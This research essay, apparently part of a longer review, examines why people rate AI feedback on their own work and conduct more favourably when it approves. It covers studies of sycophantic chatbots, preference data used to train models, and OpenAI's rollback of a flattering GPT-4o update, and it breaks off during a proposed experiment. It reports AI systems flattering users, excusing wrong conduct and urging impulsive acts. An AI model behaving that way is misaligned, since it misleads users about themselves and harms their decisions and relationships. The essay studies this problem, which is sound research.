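Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether such reactions are motivated. Many studies had found that people credit their successes to ability and effort but blame their failures on bad luck or a hard task. Miller and Ross objected in 1975 that people expect to succeed more often than they fail, and may simply take responsibility for results they expected. Alicke and Sedikides think that later evidence strongly favours the motivational explanation, but accept that expectations could still explain several findings attributed to self-enhancement.

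Bayes' rule shows how much expectations can explain. Suppose a writer thinks there is an 80% chance that her essay is good. She shows it to a judge who, as far as she knows, is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. A competent judge is right 90% of the time, and an incompetent judge is right 50% of the time.

1. A competent judge will criticise the essay if it is good and he is wrong (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08), or if it is bad and he is right (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18). The total chance is 0.26.
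2. An incompetent judge will criticise it half the time, whatever its quality.
3. If the judge criticises the essay, the chance that he is competent is therefore 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50), or 0.34.
4. If he praises it, the chance is 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50), or 0.60.

The writer initially put the chance that the judge was competent at 0.50, so she should lower that estimate after criticism and raise it after praise, even if she has no wish to feel good. The table gives the same calculation for writers with other opinions of their essays.

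| Chance that the essay is good, before feedback | Judge is competent, after praise | Judge is competent, after criticism | Essay is good, after praise | Essay is good, after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

A writer who thinks her essay is probably bad has good reason to trust a critic more than an admirer. Self-verification also predicts that she will trust the critic more, so the competence ratings that students with negative self-views gave in the 1987 one-way mirror experiment could reflect either this reasoning or self-verification.

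The confident writer can reasonably suspect that her critic is incompetent, but she should still lower her probability that her essay is good from 0.80 to 0.63, as the last column shows. Bayes' rule does not justify discounting the critic and staying at 0.80.

Expectations could explain much of the behaviour in the experiments above. Most people have good reason to think that their pancreas is healthy, so they might sensibly repeat a test that suggests otherwise. Edwards and Smith (1996) say it is widely accepted that people scrutinise information more closely when it conflicts with their beliefs. This requires no threat to the self. Someone who repeats a saliva test could be trying to find out the truth or to reach the conclusion they want. Kunda (1990) argues that people who want to be accurate think harder and attend to information more carefully, while people who want a particular conclusion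 choose the beliefs and strategies that seem most likely to lead to it.

### Evidence that Bayes' rule cannot explain

In the middle row of the table, the writer thinks her essay is equally likely to be good or bad, and she learns nothing about the judge from either praise or criticism. If she still trusts the judge more after praise than after criticism, her expectations about the essay cannot be the reason.

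In an online experiment reported in *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) asked about 1,000 Americans to judge whether feedback on their performance came from a truthful source. Participants answered a series of factual questions, then guessed how many of 100 other people they had outscored, choosing a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message saying that the true number was greater or less than their guess. The message came either from a source that always told the truth or from one that always stated the opposite, and participants estimated the chance that it was the truthful one. They could earn more by estimating accurately.

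A participant who thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below 60 learns nothing about the source's honesty from either message. Yet participants were more likely to believe the source when it told them they had done better than they thought (p < 0.001). On political questions, they rated a source 9 percentage points more likely to be truthful when its message suited their party. This difference is much smaller than the 26-point gap between praise and criticism that Bayes' rule gives for the confident writer, although her gap depends on the invented figures.

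Thaler's *Gender Differences in Motivated Reasoning* (2020) reports that men trusted good news about their performance on a quiz more than bad news, while women on average trusted both equally. Both sexes favoured their own political party to a similar extent, so women were not less biased in general. Thaler concludes that men find it especially attractive to believe that they have outperformed others. The quiz tested knowledge of politics and the United States, so the difference might not hold for other abilities.

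Participants might have guessed modestly, and if so, they had good reason to believe that the true answer was higher. The same objection applies to Sicoly and Ross, because a woman who modestly disclaims credit may privately agree with an observer who gives her more. Modesty seems a less likely explanation for Thaler's result, because the men who showed the bias were also overconfident about their scores.

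Thaler lists three other experiments in which people changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad news, and five that did not find this bias. Those experiments gave people partly informative news, and people tend to change their beliefs too little after news of any kind, which makes the bias harder to detect.

If people's motives lead them to dismiss a critical evaluator, even those who expected bad news should do so. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, 153 workers had predicted that they would fail. If they were judging only the algorithm's accuracy, failing should have raised their opinion of it. Instead, those who failed rated it as less fair than those who passed did (p = 0.02). But some of them may have predicted failure because they already thought the algorithm was unfair. Passing also promised better-paid work, so workers may have been reacting to the lost pay as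 much as to the judgment of their ability.

A more direct test is to reduce the threat without changing the feedback. *When Beliefs Yield* proposes that people evaluate evidence defensively when accepting it would mean losing a source of esteem or identity. If so, people who have just affirmed their worth in some other way should be less hostile to a critic, whereas someone following Bayes' rule would judge the critic as before. Green and colleagues report that students who could affirm themselves before receiving a low rating did not find it threatening and kept the relationship with their partner. Expectations cannot easily explain this result, but their poster gives no figures for it.

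The evidence that motivation leads people to dismiss critics is reasonably good, and Thaler's experiment is the strongest part of it. It is much less clear how much everyday resistance to criticism is motivated, because outside such experiments most people think well of their work and would doubt a critic even without such a motive.

### What a low mark for an AI response means

People who give a low mark to an AI response that criticises their work may have found a mistake in the response. They may also doubt the AI system because it disagreed with them, or be reacting to an unwelcome verdict, as the workers who were given failing results at random must have been. Such reactions can affect other judgments of a system. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review, found only a few studies of the consequences of perceived fairness, but these link it to satisfaction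 with algorithms and trust in them.

Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied trust in an algorithm that graded real coursework. According to WARC, 103 students on the online course platform Coursera submitted essays and received both the average of their peers' grades and a computed grade that corrected for the graders' biases. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of how it worked. Too much detail reduced their trust again. Among students who got the grade they expected, the amount of explanation made no difference.

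Explaining the grade helped, which suggests that some of the distrust was reasonable doubt, since an explanation is evidence that a grader is competent. But a grade below expectations is both unfavourable and surprising, so the experiment cannot show which of these made students distrustful.

Even reasonable doubts about criticism can make ratings misleading. Suppose 100 writers are each 80% sure their essay is good, and each compares two AI responses, one that praises the essay and one that criticises it. If they have no reason to think either response comes from a better judge, the two verdicts cancel out. The writers remain 80% sure, so all 100 should choose the praise as more likely to be right. If 80 of the essays are good, 20 of these choices are wrong. If the writers are overconfident and only 50 are good, 50 of the choices are wrong, but praise still wins every comparison. A reward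 model trained on these choices would learn that praise is better, although every writer was trying to pick the accurate response.

Developers need a measure other than the recipient's approval, such as an independent assessment of the work, to find out whether criticism was correct or useful. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes an experiment in which people revised their writing after feedback from AI systems that were either objective or sycophantic to different degrees. Those who received objective feedback added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 in the other conditions, so they do not seem to have ignored it. Their writing improved by 0.34 points on a 5-point scale, compared with 0.24 for those who used the most sycophantic system. However, final quality did not differ significantly between conditions after adjustment for first-draft quality and writing task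 (p = 0.959).

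## How do people rate AI feedback on their own conduct and work?

Since 2025, several research teams have asked people to rate AI feedback on their quarrels, opinions and attempts to fix a program. People gave higher ratings to AI systems that took their side in a quarrel or discussion. This preference was not clear when they were fixing code and could see whether the advice worked. Most of the researchers did not record what participants thought of themselves beforehand, so it is hard to tell whether the ratings reflect self-enhancement or self-verification.

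### Approval and disapproval after a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on conduct with 2,405 people. In two of them, 1,605 people each read a dilemma from r/AmITheAsshole, an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose four posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong but the language model GPT-4o had excused them. Participants imagined being the poster and read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and answered questions as the poster. One experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the other whether it supposedly came from an AI system or a person.

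In the third experiment, 800 people chatted with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real conflict of their own. Each conflict was very similar to an example the researchers gave, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. One version of the model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

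The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was after approval than after disapproval.

| Rating | Imagined dilemmas (tone varied) | Imagined dilemmas (source varied) | Live chats about real conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having been in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Quality of the response | +9% | +15% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's capability | +6% | higher | +8% |
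| Trust in the AI's integrity | +6% | higher | +9% |
| Likelihood of returning | +13% | higher | +13% |

Willingness to repair means wanting to apologise, make things better or change something about oneself. Participants' messages to the other person showed a similar effect. Among those who read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read an approving one.

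Approval changed people's opinions of their own conduct much less in the live chats than in the imagined dilemmas, probably because people know far more about their own conflicts than about a stranger's, and many had made up their minds long before. The live chats are also more relevant to the motives in feedback seeking, because someone who imagines being the author of a post has done nothing to feel good or bad about and has no settled view of the author's behaviour to confirm.

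In the live chats, the AI's approval raised quality ratings by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. If that is a 9% increase, the disapproving AI averaged about 5.1 and the approving one about 5.6. Participants therefore rated the disapproving AI reasonably well, even though it had condemned their behaviour for eight rounds.

Cheng and colleagues left a neutral condition out of all their experiments because they found that readers often took neutral replies as implicit approval. The gap in quality ratings between approving and disapproving replies could therefore mean that people like approval, dislike being condemned, or both.

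A participant who wanted only the truth might also have rated the disapproving AI lower. The researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so an AI system that condemned the user in every one must often have been unfair. The critical replies to the imagined dilemmas were milder, and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes them as critical but polite. In those dilemmas, the approving reply disagreed with most people's judgment, and participants still rated it higher. But each participant read only one reply, so nobody knowingly chose a flattering answer over an accurate one.

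Participants may not have noticed the flattery. In the live chats, they often described the approving AI as objective, fair or honest. Cheng and colleagues found that people mentioned objectivity about equally often whichever version of the AI they had talked to. A person motivated by self-assessment will be satisfied with flattery if she thinks it is an honest assessment.

The tone of the reply may matter too. In the experiment that varied tone, approval raised trust in the AI's integrity by an estimated 0.61 points when the replies were machine-like, but by only 0.04 points when they were warm. This suggests that people may trust a warm AI's integrity about as much when it criticizes them as when it approves. The evidence is weak, because the interaction between tone and approval was only just significant, and tone did not significantly change the effect of approval on quality ratings.

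The live chats cannot separate self-enhancement from self-verification, because the researchers asked participants whether they had been in the right only after the conversation, not before it. They also measured personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, but none of these significantly changed the effect of approval on ratings of the AI. After eight rounds of disapproval, participants still rated themselves about 4.2 on average for having been in the right, just above the middle of the seven-point scale. Many had therefore probably started out believing that they were mostly right, and for them the AI's approval both felt pleasant and confirmed their view of themselves.

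### Approval compared with neutrality

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral AI in a set of five studies with 3,075 people. It offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and a second step removed any remaining validating language from its replies. Two of the studies also included a challenging AI, which questioned the user's views and gave counterarguments.

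In one study, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI and then rated the support they received. The sycophantic AI scored higher for esteem support, such as recognising the user's strengths (by 0.73 standard deviations), for emotional support (0.54) and for giving people certainty about what to do next (0.39). It did not score significantly higher for practical advice and new perspectives (0.07).

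People therefore rate approving feedback more highly than even neutral feedback, but only on some qualities. The neutral AI may not be a true midpoint, however. People usually offer a little sympathy when someone describes a problem, so an AI with all validation removed may have seemed cold.

In another of the team's studies, with 1,099 people, participants did not blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, after one conversation with the sycophantic AI than after one with the neutral AI. Some of the change in perceived rightness that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from disapproval making people doubt themselves, not from approval making them surer. The comparison is loose, though, because the two teams asked different questions.

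Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some had no AI conversations, while the rest had up to 12 with the sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI. The conversations were about questionable behaviour, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical approval could do harm. People felt more understood by the sycophantic AI than by either of the others, and found the conversations more helpful. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, even though the AI kept no record of earlier conversations, so novelty alone does not seem to explain its appeal.

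In the last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three AIs, labelled only as Models A, B and C, and then picked the one they would most want to continue talking to. Of these, 54.6% picked the sycophantic AI. The paper's test statistic implies that the other two were picked by 125 and 102 people, but not which AI had which total. Either way, at least a fifth of the participants picked the challenging AI.

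People who picked the sycophantic AI were more likely than the others to say it understood them best. They were also more likely than those who picked the challenging AI to say theirs was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice, which suggests that some people knowingly chose criticism for its accuracy.

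The wording of the question probably helped the sycophantic AI. A person can want to keep talking to a sympathetic listener while thinking someone else gave better advice. If Ibrahim and colleagues had asked which AI's advice was best, the vote might have been closer.

A majority for the sycophantic AI is also weak evidence of self-enhancement, since most people have positive self-views for approval to confirm.

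### What "it understood me best" could mean

People may say that an AI system understands them because it describes them as they see themselves, which is what self-verifiers want, or because its replies make them feel good. The women in Sicoly and Ross's experiment who found an observer more accurate for giving them extra credit might also have said that the observer understood them better.

Suppose a man shouted at his sister and believes he treated her unfairly. One AI system replies that anyone would have lost their temper, and another agrees he was unfair. He is probably self-enhancing if he feels better understood by the first, and more likely self-verifying if he feels better understood by the second. But if he believes he was right to shout, the excuse both flatters him and confirms his view. Ibrahim and colleagues did not ask participants how they judged their own behaviour, so they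 could not identify those who thought they had acted unfairly.

"Understood" may also just mean that the AI followed the story. An AI that agrees with someone will often restate that person's account and reasons, which is good evidence that it grasped them. The neutral AI had to bring in other perspectives, which users could easily take as a sign that it had missed the point.

The two teams also gave their sycophantic AIs different instructions, which matters for people who blame themselves. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues told their AI to justify the user's *actions*, so it would have told the man that he had done nothing wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues told theirs to support the user's *views*, so it might have agreed that he had been unfair. If he preferred the first response, that would be evidence of self-enhancement, while preferring the second would be evidence of self-verification.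 People who defend their own behaviour would get much the same response from both AIs.

The three-week study measured one kind of self-view by asking participants, before and after, to compare themselves with the average person. The researchers used the answers to test whether sycophantic AI made people think more of themselves, and found no significant effect compared with the neutral AI (0.06 standard deviations). They did not use the first set of answers to check whether people with a low opinion of themselves liked the sycophantic AI less. That test would also have been imperfect, because it would have paired a general self-view with feedback on particular behaviour.

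### Opinions and emails

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, by Wajiha Naveed and Brandon Fain, describes two studies, one on opinions and one on writing. Only the opinion study collected ratings of the AI. The writing study recorded how people revised their emails and how good the emails were, but not what the writers thought of the feedback, so it cannot show whether people like criticism of their own writing.

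In the study on opinions, 200 people discussed three proposals with an AI system: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The researchers gave each person one of four versions of the same model. One had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, one was the default model, and two were sycophantic to different degrees.

On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the default model for treating their viewpoint respectfully, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Its average for respect was still 3.66, so most people did not find it rude. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default model on any of these measures.

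Extra flattery may not have raised satisfaction ratings because the default model was already flattering. In separate tests, it agreed with users' stated views in 72–80% of cases, where 50% would be neutral. Its average satisfaction rating was 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for an increase. The results therefore show only that people may not notice or reward more flattery once they have a certain amount, not that they are indifferent to it.

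The most sycophantic version did not lose approval either, although it was far less reliable. When a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer, its final answers were right 8.7% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default model and 81.9% for the accuracy-first version. But the participants were discussing policies, with no answer they could check, so they had little chance to find out how unreliable it was.

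This study cannot separate the motives well. An AI system that defends plastic bags contradicts the user's opinion without criticising the user, but people can still take disagreement as a judgment of their intelligence, so disliking it does not necessarily show a wish for consistency. The instructions changed the AI's tone as well as its opinions, since the accuracy-first version had to push back directly and skip unnecessary praise. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people minded the disagreement itself or how the AI expressed it. They adjusted the results for how confident people were in their opinions, which is not the same as a self-view, but did not test whether confident people minded disagreement more, as self-verification would predict.

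Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme and more certain mainly by presenting one-sided facts, but that people enjoyed the conversations because of the validation. This is evidence that hearing good arguments for their own side is not the only reason people enjoy agreeable chatbots. It does not settle whether people liked the validation because it was favourable or because it confirmed what they already believed.

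People in these experiments thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Participants also became more likely to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind after three weeks. It is unclear why the results differ, because the studies varied in topic and length, and Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral AI for comparison.

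The writing study comes closer to feedback on people's own work. Its 198 participants each drafted two complaint emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with advice from one of the four versions. The final quality of the emails differed by an estimated 0.03 points on a five-point scale between the accuracy-first version and the default model (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.18), so a large benefit is unlikely.

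The writers' behaviour gives a little indirect evidence of what they thought of the feedback. They had to ask for it at least twice on each email, and they averaged about three exchanges whichever version they had. If they had found the accuracy-first version unpleasant, they might have stopped sooner. But they may have asked only as often as the task seemed to require.

The sycophantic versions also flattered users' writing little more than the default model did. Naveed and Fain tested how each version's feedback on a piece of work changed when the user claimed to have written it. Excluding ties, the feedback became more positive in 79.5% of comparisons for the default model and 80.8% for the most sycophantic version, but only 64.4% for the accuracy-first version.

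Unlike most of the other researchers, Naveed and Fain asked participants about a relevant self-view, their proficiency in written English, before the writing study. If participants had also rated the feedback, the researchers could have checked whether people who thought they wrote badly were more receptive to criticism. Even then, self-verification would have been very hard to detect, because 64% described themselves as advanced and only four of the 198 chose either of the two lowest levels.

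### When people liked criticism as much or more

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, gave 24 undergraduates two faulty machine-learning programs to fix. Each student wrote down guesses about what was wrong, then worked on one program with a sycophantic chatbot and on the other with a corrective one. A separate AI model identified the student's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to go along with them, while the corrective one had no special instructions and tended to point them out.

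Students who used the corrective chatbot achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance, compared with 5% with the sycophantic one. They also rated the corrective chatbot higher for helping them consider alternative ideas, and felt they had improved the program more and been more engaged. The two chatbots' ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly.

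With 24 students, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the sycophantic AI's advantage over the neutral AI in emotional support was 0.54. Students might therefore have enjoyed the sycophantic chatbot more by a similar amount, and the experiment could have missed it. The results show that people can prefer correction in some respects, but they don't show that flattery had no appeal.

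Half of the students noticed no difference between the chatbots, and only seven described a difference related to sycophancy. Some blamed themselves for the sycophantic chatbot's poor performance. One thought it had helped less because they had asked it uninformed questions. Another student rejected the corrective chatbot's correct diagnosis and rated the chatbot low on reliability because they still believed that "overfitting may not be the problem".

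Students could run the program after each change and see whether it worked better, which may explain why they recognised that they had made more progress with the corrective chatbot. Someone who discusses a quarrel cannot check whether the advice was right. The students also had less reason to protect themselves, because the criticism concerned only their guesses about faulty programs that someone else had written. Their preference for alternative ideas fits self-assessment and self-improvement equally well, since a student would value such ideas whether she wanted to check her guess or get better at debugging. Bo and colleagues measured how strongly students believed various statements about the programs, but not how good they thought they were at programming.

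Recipients can also find praise excessive. Nelson compared feedback from ChatGPT-4 with feedback from an expert among 15 first-year trainee teachers. ChatGPT-4 consistently gave higher marks, but its uniformly positive tone seemed exaggerated and made the feedback less useful for learning. Trainees who planned to teach had good reason to want useful criticism, so the self-improvement motive may explain their reaction. They may also have thought their work was worse than ChatGPT-4's feedback suggested, in which case the praise would have contradicted their self-views. The study was very small, and the two kinds of feedback differed in source as well as tone.

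*Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (2025) reports an experiment in which 137 people received harsh reviews of their own writing. Participants accepted the criticism more readily when it came with a positive summary written by an AI system. This resembles Trope and Neter's finding that people are more willing to hear about their weaknesses after a success. However, the summary may have made the criticism more credible as well as less painful, because a reviewer who mentions both strengths and faults can seem fairer and better informed.

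That experiment measured people's confidence in their writing before and after they read the reviews. Unlike the studies of quarrels, it therefore recorded people's self-views on the trait that the feedback concerned. Self-verification predicts that people with little confidence would accept the harsh reviews more readily than confident people, and that the positive summary would help them less. Self-enhancement predicts that the summary would help both groups. The researchers used the ratings to find out how the reviews changed people's confidence, rather than to test these predictions.

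Researchers have also studied AI feedback on ideas, but they have focused more on its effects than on whether people like it. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with the help of a chatbot that tended either to confirm or to contradict their guesses. The main outcomes were whether they found the rule and how confident they became. A change in confidence doesn't show how someone would rate the chatbot, because a person who grows more confident after agreeable feedback may be pleased with the chatbot or may hardly have thought about it.

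## Does it matter whether raters judge a response about themselves or about someone else?

In most of the experiments on quarrels and opinions, people rated an AI system that had just responded to them. Developers can collect preference data from people in that position, either by paying raters to judge their own conversations or by gathering reactions from users of the finished product, but they can also pay raters to judge conversations that other people wrote.

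In one experiment in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers compare responses to someone else's mistaken belief. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, paid raters judged their own conversations. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers wrote to a model about any task or topic, read two responses, and chose the more helpful and honest one. Visitors to Chatbot Arena also vote on responses to their own messages, but they are ordinary users rather than paid raters.

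OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tries new models on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between responses shown side by side, and their patterns of use. OpenAI has also used thumbs ratings in training. It does not say who supplies the judgments behind its main reward signal, so it is unclear how much of its data comes from people judging responses addressed to them.

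### What the motives predict

Self-enhancement, self-verification and self-assessment all concern what people want to hear about themselves, so they should have their full effect only when a response is about the rater. Suppose a man tells an AI system that he refused to lend his brother money, and one response calls him sensible while another calls him mean. He has a view of himself to protect or confirm, but a stranger comparing the two responses does not. She may still prefer the response that calls him sensible, because it sounds more polite or because she would have refused too.

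People rating their own conversations may have nothing personal at stake, as when they ask for the boiling point of lead, and then these motives don't apply. Among conversations in which users made at least one claim, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found claims about how users saw themselves in only 13.3% in HH-RLHF and 9.8% in Chatbot Arena. Claims about users' own actions or work were more common, appearing in 47.9% and 63.9%, respectively.

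If raters were mainly self-enhancing, they should favour agreement more when it concerns their own actions than when it concerns facts. HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena show little sign of this. When users made valid claims about their actions or work, the more agreeable response had an advantage of 15.1 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 11.5 in Chatbot Arena, compared with 14.5 and 14.2 for valid factual claims. However, this is a weak test because many valid claims about one's own work, such as "I wrote this in Python", are not flattering.

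The possible harm from a wrong response made more difference. As it rose from low to high, the advantage of agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Perhaps Arena voters were more often asking about their own real problems, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers could be more detached about topics they were paid to raise. But Bai and colleagues had also told the crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", which could explain why they were more willing to choose correction when a wrong response could do more harm.

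Playing a role may also be enough to trigger the motives. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, approval raised quality ratings at least as much among people who imagined being in a conflict as among people who discussed a real one.

### Why outsiders might reward agreement

Sharma and colleagues provided early evidence that agreement with a user's views predicts human preference. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices, using the formula

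P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here s is the sum of the features' effects. Each effect counts as positive if response A has more of the feature, negative if B does, and zero if neither does. If the responses differ only in one feature with an effect of 0.24, a rater has a 56% chance of preferring the one with more of it, instead of 50%. This is about the largest effect of any single feature in the study. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made a response more popular.

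The HH-RLHF raters had written the messages themselves, so a response that matched the user's beliefs would usually have matched the rater's too. The raters may have wanted confirmation, or they may have thought that a response they agreed with was more accurate.

Sharma and colleagues had outside crowdworkers judge responses to messages they had not written, so the raters had no wish to see their own message confirmed. For each of 266 misconceptions, the crowdworkers compared a response that agreed persuasively with one that corrected the user and explained why. Five people judged each pair and could not look anything up. They generally preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Some may have held the same misconception, and others may have been convinced by the false argument, which the researchers had made hard to resist by selecting the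 best of 4,096 attempts. Fact-checking would help raters who make this kind of mistake, but it would help less with raters who know the truth and prefer to hear something kinder.

Some of the preference for agreement is also a justified dislike of unfair criticism. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked which responses agreed when they should not have and which strongly challenged a valid claim. In Chatbot Arena, preferred responses were 2.0 points more likely than rejected ones to agree when they should not have, but 4.1 points less likely to strongly challenge a valid claim. In HH-RLHF, the corresponding differences were 2.3 and 2.5 points.

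Even a judge with no self-image can reward agreement if its instructions favour it. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model on scores from an AI judge. They based the judge's instructions on values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and in one set they told it to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The trained model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the instructions emphasised these values, and in 36.9% when they emphasised the opposite. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, so the result shows only that it can happen. Human outsiders who think a good assistant should be supportive might judge responses similarly.

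Ratings of any kind may also explain less sycophancy than Sharma and colleagues' results seem to suggest. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training, using three tests. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in Anthropic's Claude 2 before the final stage of training, although some forms then increased.

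### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience shows that the last stage of training can still make a large difference. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company gave ChatGPT users an updated GPT-4o, which was clearly more sycophantic than the previous version. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

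User reactions contributed in two ways. First, OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Second, the users who tried the model before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and had no test specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

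This fits the prediction that people reward agreement when a response concerns them. But OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI did not report ratings of personal conversations separately from other ratings, so the users who liked the update may not have been responding to flattery about themselves.

Like users, the expert testers were talking to the model themselves, but they may have noticed more because they were evaluating it instead of asking for help. A user who gives a thumbs-up usually sees only one response, and may not realise that a franker one was possible. Users also noticed the problem, though, and their feedback was among the signals OpenAI was monitoring when it decided, within two days of completing the release, that something was wrong.

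### What outsiders think of sycophantic chatbots

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire for measuring sycophancy in conversations that have no right answer. Across three studies, 877 people read conversations between a chatbot and another person and rated the chatbot. The final scale has eight statements measuring uncritical agreement ("Supported A's viewpoint"), obsequiousness ("Showed excessive flattery") and excitement ("Was enthusiastic about the conversation").

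Outsiders could easily recognise sycophancy. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated chatbots instructed to agree and flatter 4.09 on average in the second study and 3.94 in the third, compared with 2.70 and 2.92 for chatbots instructed to challenge the user. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), research assistants who read other people's conversations also rated the more sycophantic AI system higher for flattery and agreement.

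But recognising sycophancy did not make outsiders like a chatbot more. The table shows how closely their ratings of sycophancy were related to their other opinions of the chatbot, first in the second study and then in the third.

| Opinion of the chatbot | Sycophancy overall | Uncritical agreement | Obsequiousness | Excitement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | −.08, −.11 | −.01, .02 | −.26, −.34 | .24, .25 |
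| Wanting to use it | −.01, −.01 | .01, .07 | −.18, −.23 | .29, .32 |
| Quality of information | −.11, −.11 | −.08, .00 | −.27, −.33 | .26, .26 |

Rehani and colleagues found that uncritical agreement was almost unrelated to whether outsiders trusted the chatbot or wanted to use it. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people trusted an AI system more, and were more willing to return to it, if it approved of their own behaviour. The self-evaluation motives predict this difference, but the comparison is indirect. The two teams used different chatbots and questions, and Rehani and colleagues measured correlations between opinions instead of the effect of approval. Outsiders who thought the chatbot agreed more uncritically also thought it was more empathetic (.34 in both studies), so they may still favour agreement when they want a caring response.

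Rehani and colleagues leave open whether the scale would work for people rating their own conversations. They suggest that sycophancy may be harder for its recipient to see, because agreement seems appropriate to someone who thinks they made sense. Recipients would then rate sycophantic responses more favourably than outsiders would, even if they had no wish to be flattered.

Psychologists have long studied a similar difference in how targets and bystanders judge flattery between people. Jones, Stires and colleagues (1968), in *Evaluation of an ingratiator by target persons and bystanders*, examined how the two groups judge someone who is trying to win favour. Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, pooled the research on such attempts and found that their effect depended partly on whether the judge was the target or an observer.

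### An experiment with writers and outsiders

No published experiment seems to have compared how outsiders and the person an AI response is about rate the same response. Asking outsiders to put themselves in the user's place is a poor substitute for asking the user. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), annotators found it difficult to judge responses from another user's perspective, and some skimmed long responses. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) found that outsiders were poor to fair at identifying the emotions that writers said they had expressed in their posts. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

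Essays would be a good subject for the missing experiment, because an outsider can read everything that the response is about. It could work as follows:

1. Writers rate their writing ability and how certain they are of it, then write an essay and say whether they think it is good.
2. An AI system produces one response that praises the essay and one that criticises it, equally long and detailed.
3. Each writer chooses between the two responses.
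4. An outsider of similar writing ability reads the essay, judges whether it is good, and then chooses between the same responses.

People tend to prefer responses they think are true, so the outsider's own opinion of the essay matters. The researchers should compare writers with outsiders who have the same opinion of it. The table gives invented percentages of people who choose the praise.

| Who chooses, and why | Thinks the essay is good | Thinks the essay is bad |
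|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 70 | 30 |
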